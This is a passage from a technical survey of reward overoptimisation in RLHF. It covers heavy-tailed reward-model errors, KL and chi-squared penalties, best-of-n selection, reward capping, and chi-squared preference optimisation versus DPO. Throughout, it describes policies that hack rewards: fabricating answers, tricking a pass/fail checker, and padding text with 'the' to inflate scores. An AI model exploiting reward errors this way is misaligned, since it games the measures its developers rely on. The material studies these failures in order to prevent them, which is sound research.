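| 1 in 940 | 6.8 | 0.31 | 2.5 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| 1 in a billion | 20.7 | 0.003 | 4.7 |

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* explains the contrast by comparing the ways an output can reach a high total of V + X. With Gaussian tails, each additional unit of V or X reduces the probability by a larger factor than the last, so a high total most likely comes from moderate amounts of both. When tails fall like exp(−√x), each additional unit reduces the probability by a smaller factor than the last, so nearly all of a high total most likely comes from just one of the two. Exponential tails are the boundary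 between these cases. In the opposite theorem, the average true reward grows without limit when X has a tail that falls faster than any exponential and V is independent of X and has no upper bound.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out the boundary case, using V uniform between 0 and 1 and an exponential error. Once the threshold exceeds 1, raising it further does not change the average V of the selected outputs. That average stays at 0.58 if the average error is 1, and at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1, compared with 0.5 without selection. With a power-law error, the average V first rises as the threshold increases, then falls back to 0.5. On the way, U and V become negatively correlated among the selected outputs. This happens because an output with a lower V needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power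 law, the larger the error needed, the further the actual error tends to exceed it.

They also computed the average of V numerically for a log-normal error. It rose, fell and then rose again to a new high, but they warn that the computation may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, the average must eventually return to 0.5 by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues, which applies because V is bounded and a log-normal error is subexponential.

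The decline can start only under extreme selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both V and the error X power-law tails, with the heavier tail on X, and made X small compared with V. The harmful effect appeared only after selecting about the top one in four million, so the proxy would have looked reliable in a test with moderate selection.

Kwa and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. They gave V twice the standard deviation of X, except where X came from a Lévy distribution, whose variance is infinite. With normal errors, V rose throughout. With log-normal errors or errors from a Student t-distribution, V peaked at an n of around 100 or 1,000 in five of six combinations, and at a much larger n in the sixth. With Lévy errors, V never rose noticeably above zero.

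### When the error depends on quality

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to the 2023 post, proves that if the error is independent of the true reward V, selecting outputs whose proxy reward is at least t cannot lower the average true reward. For any fixed error x, this selection removes the outputs with V below t − x, and removing the lowest values cannot lower the average.

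A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called the independence assumption implausible. People usually choose a proxy because it works in ordinary situations, but it may behave quite differently elsewhere. For example, an expert's rating of a research proposal is normally informative, but not if the proposal contains extremely skilled manipulation. The authors agreed that this kind of failure is probably more important overall, but they had wanted to show that optimisation can fail even when the error is unrelated to quality.

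Weaker, reasonable-sounding assumptions are often not enough. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is Gaussian with variance 1, and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 if V lies between −1 and 1 and exactly zero otherwise. The proxy is therefore right on average at every level of quality, and perfect for the best and worst outputs. If the errors were independent with variance 4, selecting outputs with U above 100 would give an average V of about 20. In this example, a score that high almost always comes from an output with V between −1 and 1 and a large error, because an output with no error would need V itself to exceed 100. As the threshold rises, the average V tends to 1, not 0 as the paper states, because outputs with V near 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass and so make up nearly all of those selected. With either value, the average no longer grows without limit. Exponential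 tilting leads to the same limit. Removing the error from the best outputs makes optimisation far less useful, because those outputs no longer gain from large positive errors while mediocre ones still do.

For jointly Gaussian V and X, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence need not be harmful. If V has the larger variance, its average still rises without limit as the threshold on U increases, whatever the covariance. The condition on the variances matters. For a high threshold t, the average of V is approximately

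t × (Var V + Cov(V,X)) / Var U.

If V has variance 1, X has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, this is −0.25t, so stronger selection makes the outputs steadily worse even though every tail is Gaussian.

Heavy-tailed errors can do even more harm when they depend on the true reward V. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which V is exponential with average 1 and worse outputs tend to have larger errors. With the x⁻³ tail used above, selecting outputs with U above 100 lowers the average of V to about one millionth, close to its minimum of zero. A lighter power-law tail lowers it faster, because a very large error is then even stronger evidence of a bad output. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which V has no minimum. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of V, but its tail is heavier for worse outputs. As the selection threshold rises, the average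 V of the selected outputs goes to minus infinity.

Dependence between the error and the true reward mainly weakens the reassuring theorems, since the theorem about low-KL policies does not require independence. Because the reward models they examined appeared light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains the decline in true reward that Gao and colleagues measured.

### When the true reward is heavy-tailed too

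If V also has a heavy upper tail, a small KL divergence no longer keeps V's average near its starting value. A low-KL policy could then achieve a huge proxy reward through real improvements, errors or both. Under threshold selection with independent V and X, high proxy rewards usually come mainly from whichever variable has the heavier tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when both are power laws and V has the heavier tail, the correlation between U and V among the selected outputs approaches 1.

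A heavy lower tail in V is more worrying. If losses followed the same x⁻³ law, a policy could lower its average true reward by 15 with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, by causing losses above 1,000 in 1% of cases. Keeping the policy close to a safe reference would not prevent this, because the reference is safe only because it causes such losses just once in a billion attempts.

Developers can remove a heavy tail in the proxy by capping the reward, but a cap can introduce a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so an agent whose reward is capped at both ends has no incentive to account for how far gains or losses exceed those limits.

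### Whether training would find such a policy

The theorem proves only that bad low-KL policies exist. Kwa and colleagues stress that these are one family of high-scoring policies among many. With an unbounded reward and a fixed β, they think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which may let the true reward rise too.

Reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it. If an answer's probability stays at one in a billion, a run with two million samples has a 0.2% chance of drawing it. Training is therefore unlikely to reach the policies in the first example in one step. It could reach them gradually if slightly faulty answers get slightly higher rewards, because each update would then make somewhat worse answers common enough to sample.

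Kwa and colleagues argue that a KL limit makes a bad result more likely. They imagine a policy that can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how severely. Once the average proxy reward is large, the policy loses little reward by lowering the quality of its ordinary answers, and doing so lets it exploit the reward more severely within the same KL limit. Their argument about the direction of training is informal, but the capped example above shows that the optimal policy itself can behave this way.

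They also ran an experiment in which training could reach the error gradually. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using PPO with an adaptive penalty that aimed for a KL divergence of 0.5. An ordinary reward model served as the true reward, and the proxy reward added an artificial heavy-tailed error based on how many times the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the answers were still reasonable but used "the" more often. Later they consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward exceeded one billion. The experiment shows that PPO can find a heavy-tailed error despite a KL target, at least when training can increase the error gradually. However, its answers were visibly broken, unlike the theorem's policies, which are nearly undetectable. They also note that capping the rewards would have prevented this.

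## Whether the errors of real reward models are heavy-tailed

The reward models that researchers have examined look mostly light-tailed on ordinary text, which makes the failure described above less likely for current systems. This evidence is limited because researchers can measure the tail of the proxy reward U but not the tail of the error X, and because a sample of answers contains almost no information about scores too rare to appear in it.

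### How to test a tail

A quantile plot compares a sample with a known distribution, such as the normal. The researcher sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at its rank under that distribution. If the sample has the same shape as the distribution, the points lie close to a straight line. The exponential distribution is an especially useful comparison because it lies at the edge of the light-tailed class. The right-hand end of an exponential plot stays roughly straight or bends downwards if the sample's tail is light, and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy.

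The Hill estimator measures the weight of a power-law tail. It divides each of the k largest scores by the score ranked k + 1 and averages the logarithms of these ratios. For a tail of x⁻³, the result is about 1/3. Researchers plot the estimate for many values of k and look for a level stretch. The method can miss heavy tails that are not power laws, such as the log-normal. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate, even though the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary.

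Such estimates are easy to get wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, fitted a tail index to toxicity scores for text from four language models. The index is positive for a power-law tail, zero for an exponential or Gaussian one, and negative for a bounded one. Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was 0.009 with 30,000. The smaller run had only 100 scores in the top 5%, and Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 such scores, or about 31,400 prompts. The results also depended on the cut-off used to define the tail. Two of the models seemed to differ at one of five cut-offs but not at the other four.

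Zhou's toxicity scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, yet the index was 0.9 to 1.2, indicating a very heavy tail. The fitted curve matched the data poorly for three of the four models. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0. But log-odds are a different score, and optimisation depends on the tail of whichever score training maximises.

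### Measurements on reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B.

| Reward model | Texts scored | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | Close to normal |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 sequences of random tokens | Ambiguous |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat | Close to normal |

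In the ambiguous case, the upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, and an outlier on the exponential plot could indicate a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 among the highest scores, which would correspond to a tail of x⁻⁵, but it fluctuated at lower scores. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the text written by Llama because a chat model is a much more realistic reference policy than random tokens.

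Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on competition mathematics. The top 20% of scores followed a normal curve, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks. In *Sample, Don't Search* (2025), scores for a single grade-school mathematics problem formed a mixture of two normal distributions with each of three reward models. The paper suggests that training on preferred and rejected answers pushes the scores into two groups. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes common open reward models as roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt, and some of its experiments needed heavy tails to be added artificially.

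*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) is an apparent exception, because it reports tails ranging from light to heavy across 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each. But it uses the term "heavy tail" differently. Its Hill estimates, calculated after scaling the rewards to a maximum of 1, measure how closely the top answers cluster near that maximum. A heavy tail in this sense means that many answers score close to the maximum, not that a few score far above the rest.

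### Scores too rare to sample

Suppose a reward model wrongly gives an enormous score to one in a million of the reference policy's answers. A sample of 16,000 answers would contain none of these 98% of the time, but a policy trained with a KL budget of one nat could produce them about 9.5% of the time. Even if a researcher finds no faulty scores in 16,000 answers, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of such scores is below about one in 5,300. Any claim about rarer scores assumes that the tail continues the pattern seen in the sample.

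To look beyond random samples, Kwa and colleagues ran an automated search for text that Starling scored highly. The results had modest rewards and were extremely improbable under Llama. Using the best of them in 1% of answers would require more than ten nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only a few hundredths of a point. With the same divergence, tilting a normally distributed reward would raise its average by more than four standard deviations. The search therefore found no way to get a high reward with little KL divergence, but it covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences.

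Zhang and colleagues instead trained a policy to exploit a newer Skywork reward model. Under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. This shows that light tails on ordinary answers may not persist once a policy is trained to exploit the reward model. It does not show that a low-KL exploit exists, because the theorem concerns the reference policy and this tail belongs to the trained one.

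Researchers can score every possible answer when the answers are very short. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scored every one-token reply to a question about the greatest thing ever, covering about 256,000 tokens for reward models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. Each model's highest score is therefore the true maximum for one-token replies, but scoring every two-token reply would require more than 16 billion scores with the Llama 3 vocabulary.

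Real rewards can be heavy-tailed only in the "effective" sense described earlier, so how far the curve extends matters more than its formal class. For example, a log-normal score is always heavy-tailed, but most of its distribution looks nearly normal if its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.1. A score ten times the typical one then has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹⁷, so raising the average by making such scores more likely would take a large KL divergence.

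### The tail of the error

Kwa and colleagues measured the proxy reward U, but a guarantee about the true reward V depends on the error X. They regard a light-tailed U as strong evidence that X is light-tailed too, unless V and X are both heavy-tailed and cancel out, which they consider unusual. For example, an answer that leaks a company's customer records might have a true reward of −10,000 but get an ordinary score of 1 from the reward model. The error would be 10,001, but the answer would not stand out in a plot of the scores. A heavy-tailed U is also ambiguous, because its extreme values could come from V rather than X.

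Researchers can measure errors more directly on problems with checkable answers. If V is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, all wrong answers have the same true reward, so any variation in their scores is variation in their errors. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more.

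### Why light-tailed rewards are still overoptimised

If errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty should not lower the true reward. Open reward models look light-tailed, yet Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this happened because error and true reward are not independent, since selecting for large errors may produce features that people dislike. They also mention that a better search might find heavy tails in open models, or that OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors while open ones do not. They did not test any of these explanations.

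Majka and El-Mhamdi showed, for jointly Gaussian V and X, that dependence alone does not guarantee a decline. But the kind of dependence that Yano and colleagues found, a wider spread among wrong answers, does produce a decline even if every tail is Gaussian.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Scores for correct answers have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows what happens when a developer keeps only answers that score above a threshold.

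| Threshold | KL (nats) | Share of kept answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 66% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 64% |
| 3 | 3.8 | 50% |
| 4 | 6.0 | 26% |
| 5 | 8.4 | 7% |

Mild selection favours correct answers because their average is higher. Strong selection favours wrong answers because their scores spread further. For best-of-n, Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point by noting that the highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting this equal for correct answers (c) and wrong ones (w) gives

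n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

or about 7 draws in the example.

A KL penalty has the same problem. Exponential tilting multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by

exp[(μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²)].

As β falls, the first term initially helps, but the second grows faster. In the example, accuracy peaks at 60% when β is 1.25, then falls to 38% at β = 0.5 and about 0.2% at β = 0.25.

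Yano and colleagues confirmed the pattern in simulations, and accuracy also declined at large n in some of their real data. The variances are weaker evidence, because very low scores for bad answers also increase the variance but do not affect which answer wins. *Whether or Where?* (2026) directly examines the top scores of 13 reward models. On a set of Python problems, the wrong answers with the highest scores looked polished, not malformed. The outcome also depended on which model wrote the answers, so a tail test with one reference policy may be a poor guide to another. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points between its peak and n = 32 on answers from Claude 3 Haiku, but by 1.1 points on answers from Llama 3 8B.

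### Bounded rewards

Developers can remove the heavy tail by bounding the reward, but a policy can still exploit a bounded reward completely. Suppose a program marks each answer as pass or fail, and the reference policy answers correctly 10% of the time, tricks the program 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. Tilting multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so correct answers stay ten times as common as tricks. If the tilted policy always passes, it is correct 91% of the time and has a divergence of 2.2 nats. A policy that always uses the trick gets the same perfect score with a divergence of 4.6 nats. A KL penalty favours the first policy, but the pass/fail reward alone does not favour either.

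Learned rewards have no natural limits, so developers have to impose them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several ways of doing this, using PPO and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Their preferred method gives each answer a reward of σ(U − U_ref), where U is the answer's score and U_ref is the score of an answer from the reference policy. This reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to the reference answer. The table shows how often another language model judged the trained policy better than its starting point, after a correction for length.

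| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits followed the running mean, which rose as scores rose. Fixed ceilings worked better in a separate test, and lower ceilings helped more.

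These results do not show that heavy tails caused the collapse. Fu and colleagues mainly credit the sigmoid with stabilising the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict future rewards. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no critic. The sigmoid also barely improved the best policy reached during training, and mostly made the choice of when to stop less important. It never changes which of two answers to a prompt scores higher, so best-of-n would choose the same answer with or without it.

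The bound must also apply to each answer separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a developer applies a sigmoid to the average reward instead, rare, enormous scores can still bring the bounded average close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Nearly optimal policies then have about the same true reward as the reference policy.

Clipping each reward does harm when the extreme values are real. Suppose one trading strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. The second strategy loses about 3 a day on average. If the developer clips daily rewards to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn about 1.99 a day, so training selects it over the safe one.

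## Chi-squared divergence and the coverage of the reward model's data

A KL limit fails against heavy-tailed errors because KL divergence depends only on the logarithm of the density ratio. Chi-squared divergence (χ²) depends on the ratio itself, so limiting it also limits how much the average error can grow, as long as the error has finite variance under the reference policy.

### A limit that needs only a finite variance

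Let ρ be the density ratio π(y|x)/π₀(y|x). Chi-squared divergence is the variance of ρ under the reference policy:

χ²(π‖π₀) = E₀[(ρ − 1)²] = E_π[ρ] − 1.

For the trained policy in the three-reply example, the ratios are 0.02, 1 and 5.9, so χ² is 0.50 × 0.98² + 0.10 × 4.9² = 2.88. For small changes, χ² is about twice the KL divergence. In general, KL is at most log(1 + χ²), because the average of a logarithm never exceeds the logarithm of the average. A cap on χ² therefore also caps KL, but the converse does not hold.

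The limit on the average error has a short proof. The quantity ρ − 1 averages zero under the reference policy, so

E_π[X] − E₀[X] = E₀[(ρ − 1)(X − E₀[X])].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. This gives

E_π[X] − E₀[X] ≤ σ_X√χ²,

where σ_X is the ordinary standard deviation of the error. The same limit applies to a fall in the average, and to U and V with their own standard deviations. In the three-reply example, σ_X is 1.11 and the limit is 1.88, while the actual rise in error is 1.72. The limit based on KL was 2.48.

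With KL, using the standard deviation as σ_X can be a serious mistake. In the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 fault, the standard deviation was 0.1 points, but a policy within one nat could inflate its average score by 1.6 points. If χ² is at most 1, the standard deviation is the right number to use, and the inflation in that example cannot exceed 0.1 points.

The difference is greatest for the policies that a KL limit fails to rule out, which make extremely rare, extremely large errors slightly more likely. The table uses the earlier power-law error, and all three policies in it raise the average error by 15.

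| Errors above | Reference probability | New probability | KL (nats) | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10 million |
| 10,000,000 | 10⁻²¹ | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 1 billion |

KL falls towards zero while χ² grows. If developers capped χ² at 1, a policy could produce errors above 1,000 in at most about one answer in 32,000, and its average error could rise by no more than 0.87.

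If the tail were x⁻² or heavier, the variance would be infinite and the limit would disappear. Developers also have to estimate σ_X from a sample, and if the sample misses a rare fault, the estimate will be too low.

### Coverage

The average of ρ over the trained policy's outputs equals 1 + χ². Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call this a coverage coefficient, and it describes how well data from the reference policy represents the trained policy's outputs. If the trained policy always gives the same answer, the coefficient is 2 when the reference policy gives that answer half the time, and 1,000 when the reference policy gives it once in 1,000 attempts.

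As a rule of thumb from statistics, n answers from the reference policy are worth about n/(1 + χ²) answers from the trained policy for estimating an average. In the three-reply example, a test on 16,000 reference answers is worth about 4,100 answers from the trained policy. For the policy that makes errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers, the same test is worth less than one answer.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to argue for χ² over KL. A reward model trained on the reference policy's answers is accurate on average for those answers, and χ² limits how much of that accuracy is lost on another policy's answers. The argument assumes that the compared answers came from the reference policy. If they came from a different model, developers should measure the divergence from that model instead.

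### Linear reweighting

Suppose training maximises E_π[U] − (β/2)χ². The best policy then has the density ratio

ρ = max(0, (U − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An answer's probability grows in proportion to its score above λ, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

In the three-reply example with β = 0.25, this policy agrees with the user 52% of the time, changes the subject 48% of the time and never corrects the user. The exponentially tilted policy with the same β agrees 92% of the time. Its average true reward is −0.91, compared with −0.52 for the chi-squared policy, and both are far below the 0.40 before training.

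Developers can also apply the formula without training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) describes a method that draws n answers, gives each the weight max(0, (U − λ)/β), and samples one according to the weights. As n grows, ordinary best-of-n moves further from the reference policy, but this method approaches a fixed policy set by β. The paper's guarantee for ordinary best-of-n depends on the largest density ratio of the comparison policy, which is usually much greater than the average ratio.

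### Correlated proxies

The σ_X√χ² limit treats all error as potentially harmful. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) derive a guarantee from the correlation between the proxy U and the true reward V. They call U an r-correlated proxy if this correlation is r > 0 over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. They define reward hacking as what occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

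The definition matches how people choose proxies. For example, a traffic planner might reward average speed because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. The proxy can still be arbitrarily wrong about behaviour that ordinary drivers never show. Learned rewards can also meet the definition. If a reward model's mean squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of V, its correlation with V is at least 1 − ε.

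Their main theorem states that, for any policy that only does things the reference policy can do,

ΔV/σ_V ≥ (1/r) × (ΔU/σ_U − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The proof applies the Cauchy–Schwarz limit to u − rv, where u and v are the rewards U and V rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The variance of u − rv under that policy is 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r², so its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Rearranging gives the theorem.

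Suppose r = 0.6 and the problem has a single step, such as answering one prompt. Suppose also that the policy reweights answers linearly, with ρ = 1 + cu, where c is small enough that no probability becomes negative. Then χ² = c², and the normalised proxy gain ΔU/σ_U is c, or √χ². Since √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8, the theorem guarantees a normalised true gain of at least (1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.33√χ². The actual gain is r times the proxy gain, or 0.6√χ².

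No policy with the same χ² has a larger guarantee. The factor is (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which is 0.10 at r = 0.2, 0.33 at r = 0.6 and 0.63 at r = 0.9.

The theorem also applies to the earlier example, in which the model starts with 49% correct answers and 1% fabrications and r is 0.73. The table shows the effect of replacing the KL penalty with a χ² penalty.

| β | Correct | Fabricated | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
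|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 96% | 4% | 1.04 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 1.98 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 0.02 | 49% | 51% | 25.5 | −1.17 | −1.00 |

Exponential tilting gained at most 0.16 at any β. With linear reweighting, almost all the "I don't know" answers become correct ones before fabrications become common. Strong optimisation still ruins the policy, but only after the guarantee has turned negative. A developer who knew r could calculate the guarantee without seeing V, and stop in time. But r is difficult to estimate, because a sample of 50 answers would contain no fabrications about 60% of the time, which would make the proxy look perfect.

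Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found a tighter guarantee by working out the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation:

ΔV/σ_V ≥ r·(ΔU/σ_U) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (ΔU/σ_U)²).

Only the part of the policy's change that did not raise the proxy lowers the guarantee. For the linearly reweighted policy with r = 0.6, χ² equals the square of the normalised proxy gain, so the subtracted term is zero and the guarantee is 0.6√χ². In the fabrication example, the guarantee equals the actual gain in all three rows.

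Neither guarantee ensures an improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem in which some policy improves both rewards, yet their lower limit never exceeds zero. A developer who maximises the limit would then keep the reference policy, which is safe but brings no improvement.

### A test with language models

Laidlaw and colleagues compared χ² and KL penalties in four other simulated tasks and in a language-model experiment based on Coste and colleagues' set-up. The language-model policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model had 70 million, and a reward model with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. For each setting, they trained five policies with different random seeds. The table shows the median true reward and standard deviation for the best strength of each penalty.

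| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Reference policy | 16.37 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 |
| KL penalty | 16.81 ± 0.27 |
| χ² penalty | 16.94 ± 0.07 |

Either penalty prevents the collapse. The gap between them is 0.13, which is within the spread of the KL runs, so the experiment does not show that χ² gives better answers at its best setting. The χ² runs were more consistent. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained policies with the reference policy, the χ² policies won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL policies had a median win rate of 51.5%, but one of the five won only 12% of the time.

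The χ² penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths. It beat the reference policy at five consecutive settings, from 0.0008 to 0.08, while the KL penalty did so at two, 0.025 and 0.08. The wider range could matter more than the best score, because Laidlaw and colleagues used the true reward to choose the best strength, which developers normally cannot do.

Laidlaw and colleagues' experiment tested the effect of adding χ² to an unusual KL penalty, rather than comparing χ² with the standard penalty, KL(π‖π₀). They added the penalties directly to the training loss, using the estimator k3 for KL and ρ + 1/ρ − 2 for χ². Tang and Munos showed that k3 in the loss gives the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), which swaps the two policies. The same calculation for the χ² term gives the gradient of χ²/2 + KL(π₀‖π).

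### From DPO to χPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the implicit reward that comes from rearranging the tilting formula, β log ρ(y) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. DPO therefore adjusts the policy to minimise the average of

−log σ(β log ρ(y⁺) − β log ρ(y⁻))

over all comparisons, where y⁺ is the answer that the person chose and y⁻ is the other one.

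Because of the logarithm, a modest preference can correspond to a very large change in the policy. A 73% preference means a reward difference of 1, so with β = 0.1 the log density ratios must differ by 10. If the rejected answer keeps its old probability, the preferred one must become about 22,000 times as probable.

Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO to get an algorithm they call χPO. They replace log ρ with the link function

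φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ.

The same 73% preference now requires the preferred answer to become only 8.8 times as probable. This link function corresponds to a penalty of β(χ²/2 + KL), because the derivative of (z − 1)²/2 + z log z is z + log z.

The KL term is included so that the reward can be recovered from the policy, as DPO's rearrangement requires. Under a pure χ² penalty, the best policy gives some answers a probability of exactly zero, as it did with corrections in the three-reply example. That policy would be the same whether the proxy reward for a correction was 0.5 or −100, so the reward cannot be recovered from it. With the KL term, φ goes to minus infinity as ρ goes to zero, so every answer keeps some probability. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, list the divergences that allow this rearrangement, which include the mixture but not pure χ². The weight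 on KL can be very small, since Huang and colleagues prove the same guarantee for any positive weight up to 1.

The χ² term limits how far any single answer can move. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R. At least one answer has a density ratio of 1 or less, so its φ is at most 1. The φ of any other answer can be higher by at most R/β. For ratios above 1, ρ is smaller than φ(ρ), so

ρ ≤ 1 + R/β.

Under a KL penalty, the same argument gives only ρ ≤ exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this cap is about 22,000, compared with 11 for the other cap. An answer that the reference policy gives once in a billion attempts would remain extremely rare under either. With β = 0.04, however, the KL cap rises to 72 billion, which no longer restricts how often the policy can give that answer, while the other cap rises only to 26.

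### Competing with any policy the data covers

A χ² penalty also leads to a guarantee in which the trained policy's own distance from the reference does not appear. The argument is easiest to follow with an explicit reward model and a pure χ² penalty. Let π maximise E_π[U] − (β/2)χ², let π* be any other policy, and let s and s* be the square roots of their χ² divergences. Since π has the higher penalised proxy reward, π* can lead it in proxy reward by at most (β/2)(s*² − s²). Reward error can understate π* by at most σ_X·s* and overstate π by at most σ_X·s. Adding these up, the true reward of π falls short of that of π* by at most

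(β/2)s*² + σ_X·s* + [σ_X·s − (β/2)s²].

The bracket never exceeds σ_X²/(2β), however far π has moved, because the penalty grows with the square of s while the possible error grows only in proportion to s. If β is σ_X/s*, the whole expression is at most 2σ_X·s*. For example, if σ_X is 0.1 and π* always gives an answer that the reference policy gives half the time, then s* is 1 and the shortfall is at most 0.2.

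The same steps work for a KL penalty if the error is sub-Gaussian. The advantage of χ² is that σ_X is the standard deviation rather than the sub-Gaussian scale, so a reward model's mean squared error is enough to calculate the guarantee.

The theorem for χPO has a similar form. With n comparisons between answers from the reference policy, the shortfall against π* is at most proportional to √(C*/n), where C* is the coverage coefficient of π*. The known guarantees for DPO replace C* with the largest coverage coefficient of any policy the model could represent, and this coefficient can be extremely large. *SquareχPO* (2025) attributes the improvement to the linear term in φ, which makes the method pessimistic about answers that the data does not cover.

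Wu and colleagues cite a proof that learning from fixed data with a KL penalty can also depend only on the coverage of the best policy. That result concerns the penalised reward, whereas Huang and colleagues measure the true reward without a penalty.

### A four-answer example

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem that has four possible answers. In the table, n is the number of comparisons.

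| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Bad | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

The learner knows that either the good answer or the bad one is worth 1, but not which. In about 14% of datasets, neither appears in any comparison, so the learner cannot tell from the data. Suppose it then guesses wrong and fits the reward in the last column. No method could reliably find the good answer, but a cautious method should still do about as well as always giving the baseline answer, which has a coverage coefficient of only 2.

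For n = 1,000, the formulas for the two optimal policies give the following shortfalls in true reward against that baseline.

| β | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| 0.072 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| 0.010 | 0.50 | 0.012 |

With β at 0.032, DPO gives the bad answer almost every time, while χPO gives it 0.8% of the time. DPO also lowers the probability of every answer in the data, including the ones that people preferred. Researchers have often seen this in real DPO runs.

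The example is weaker evidence against DPO than the paper suggests. At β = 0.145, DPO loses only 0.03, although χPO at its best setting loses about a tenth of that. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that no β is good enough for DPO.

### Reddit summaries

Huang and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4o judged its summaries against a baseline. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three seeds. An epoch is one pass through the data.

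| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
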